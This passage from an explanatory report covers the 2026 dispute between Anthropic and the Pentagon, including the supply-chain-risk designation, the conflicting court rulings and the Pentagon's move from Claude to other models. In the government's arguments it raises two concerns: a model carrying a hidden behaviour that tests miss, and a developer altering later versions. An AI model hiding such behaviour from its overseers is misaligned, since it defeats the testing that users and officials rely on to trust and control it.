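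Google has confirmed that the agreement exists but has not discussed its details. A spokeswoman said the company remained committed to the view that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Without the agreement's text, outsiders can't tell whether the limits are binding promises or statements of intent. Even if they are binding, Google would struggle to detect a breach on a network it can't see.

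The clause on filters could require a little work or a lot, depending on how the system refuses certain requests. If a separate program blocks them, an engineer can change its settings in minutes. If the model learned in training to refuse them, the developer may have to train a new version and send it across the air gap.

Google also says it can't remotely shut down the air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud, according to *Google expands on-premises AI for sovereign data needs* (Tarre, 2026). This is a general statement about the product, made to customers worldwide. It fits the design, since there is no connection to carry a shutdown command, but the site still depends on Google for updates.

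### How the dispute with Anthropic developed

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave commercial customers, and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

In the fall of 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its limits on Claude's use with "all lawful uses." The AI strategy memo of January 9, 2026 required similar wording in every contract for AI services. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without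 the limits.

Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its technology and gave departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and said no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The formal decision followed on March 3 under two laws. A memo soon afterward gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its systems.

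Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because each law has its own route for appeals. Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the government's actions on March 26, but the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, declined on April 8 to suspend the other designation. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company therefore couldn't take part in new Pentagon contracts but could keep working with other agencies.

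### The government's case and the company's

The government argues that the military must be able to use its tools for every lawful mission, and that public officials should decide which missions those are. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. A commander relying on a model during an attack can't wait for a company to approve its use, or wonder whether the company will withdraw support.

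The government also argues that an air gap doesn't end a developer's influence. The military has to keep replacing its models, and the developer decides how to train each new one. Tests can miss a hidden behavior that appears only in rare conditions. Ending Anthropic's own contracts would still leave Claude inside other contractors' products. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

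Anthropic says that once Claude is running on a classified system, the company can't see users' questions, change the model or shut it down, and the limits on its use exist only in the contract. The government and its cloud providers test each new version before anyone relies on it. Anthropic also says that before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company didn't object to Claude's use in the operation abroad. It argues that a real saboteur would have signed the contract quietly instead of refusing in public.

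Anthropic also defends the limits themselves, saying that Claude is not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI can do in surveillance. The Pentagon had worked under these limits for about two years without recording a supply chain concern. It was free to choose another supplier, and Anthropic offered to help with the change. Anthropic sees the designation as punishment for its public statements, and points out that the Pentagon kept using Claude and negotiating afterward.

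The technical disagreement narrowed during the case. In a statement on March 17, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. In his next statement, a week later, he discussed only the risk from updates. The government later told the court that real-time access was not its "true concern", and conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Engineering tests can't answer the remaining question of whether a supplier that refuses a contract term is more likely to tamper with a later version.

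### Conflicting rulings in August and September

On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the government. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) is the fullest secondary account of the second ruling.

| Issue | California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit majority, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 of the laws on the armed forces | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
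| What counts as a risk | Sabotage or similar subversion by an adversary | Manipulation by any person, whatever the motive |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against public criticism | The government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Notice before the decision | The Constitution required it, and the government showed no urgency | The need for speed allowed notice afterward |
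| Result | The court set the designation aside | The designation stands |

Part of the conflict comes from the wording of the two laws. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in Section 3252. The majority accepted that Anthropic may have noble intentions, but held that the 2018 law covers what a supplier does to its product regardless of the reason. It also rejected the argument that the military could keep the version it had tested, reasoning that the department can't use AI systems "trapped in amber". The rulings are harder to reconcile on free speech, where the two courts drew different conclusions about the government's motive from the same events.

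Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in the 2018 law as covering only deliberate, deceptive subversion, because the words around it include "sabotage". She warned that under the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the government's demands or risk a designation of its own.

The September ruling matters more for classified work than Lin's ruling because it keeps Anthropic out of the Pentagon's supply chain. Lin's ruling still protects the company from Hegseth's ban on other business with military contractors. The government admitted that this ban had no basis in law.

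Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse expects the full court to grant a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

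### Replacing Claude

The Pentagon was replacing the model while the courts considered the designation. When Michael gave his 90 percent figure on September 10, he expected the rest of the classified work to move by the end of the month. The department does not appear to have confirmed publicly that it met that date. Michael did not explain what the 90 percent measured. A count of users could give a very different figure from a count of systems, and the systems hardest to move may have been in the last 10 percent. If the 180-day period began on March 6, it ended on September 2, so the move was slightly late.

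How long it takes to remove a model depends on how deeply a system uses it. When people only chat with the model, an administrator can remove access quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models within about a week. Removing a model from software built around it takes longer, because engineers first have to find every place that calls it, including inside contractors' products. Trade associations told the court that their members might have to redesign their government products to keep their military contracts. Microsoft also warned of disruption to existing defense systems and argued for an orderly transition, according to MeriTalk.

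Engineers then adapt the instructions for the new model, since two models may respond differently to the same instruction. An agent that calls other software may also fail if the new model formats its requests differently. Staff can run both models on the same questions, show users only the old model's answers, and compare the results. They can then release the new model gradually, as they would a new version.

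Running two models does not necessarily require twice the hardware. Halfway through the move, each model in the worked example would serve a peak of 225,000 tokens a second and need two racks. The fifth rack could still be the spare for both, loading whichever model had lost a rack. This assumes the new model is about as large and as fast as the old one.

Several conditions probably helped the Pentagon change models. Maven's users reach models through Palantir's software, so the documents, access rules and screens could stay in place while Palantir changed the model. OpenAI's models were already approved in Microsoft's Secret and Top Secret clouds, and the agreements with eight companies in May added other suppliers. Claude also kept working during the change. If it had stopped in February, staff would have had to choose and test a replacement during an outage.

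Michael called the result "great" and said Maven's users had found Grok "way faster" than both ChatGPT and Anthropic's models. That speed may depend partly on the hardware and the number of users. These are also secondhand impressions from an official who led the dispute. The Pentagon has published no test scores from before and after the change, so outsiders can't tell whether the analysts' work got better or worse.

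### Reliance on one supplier

Michael said the Pentagon had been wrong to be "solely reliant on one model", regardless of the dispute with Anthropic. Vincent reports him as saying that any single model might fall behind its competitors and leave troops with a weaker tool. He wants the Pentagon to have several models because the leading one can change every month.

Having several models protects an agency only against problems the models don't share. If all of them run on one cloud or in one contractor's platform, a fault or a contract dispute there could stop them all. Palantir's software apparently made it easier for Maven to change models, but it also means replacing Palantir would be a much larger job. If every supplier has to accept the same "lawful use" terms, the Pentagon will be able to choose between models on quality and price, but the limits on their use will differ little.

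An agency can prepare for the loss of a model by owning the instructions and test questions for its work, and by avoiding features that only one developer offers. Its contract can allow it to keep running a delivered model for a fixed period, perhaps a year, after the agreement ends. A backup model that nobody uses may fail when the agency needs it, because its instructions and connections to other software go out of date. Sending one day's routine work to the backup every three months would reveal most of those faults while the main model is still available.
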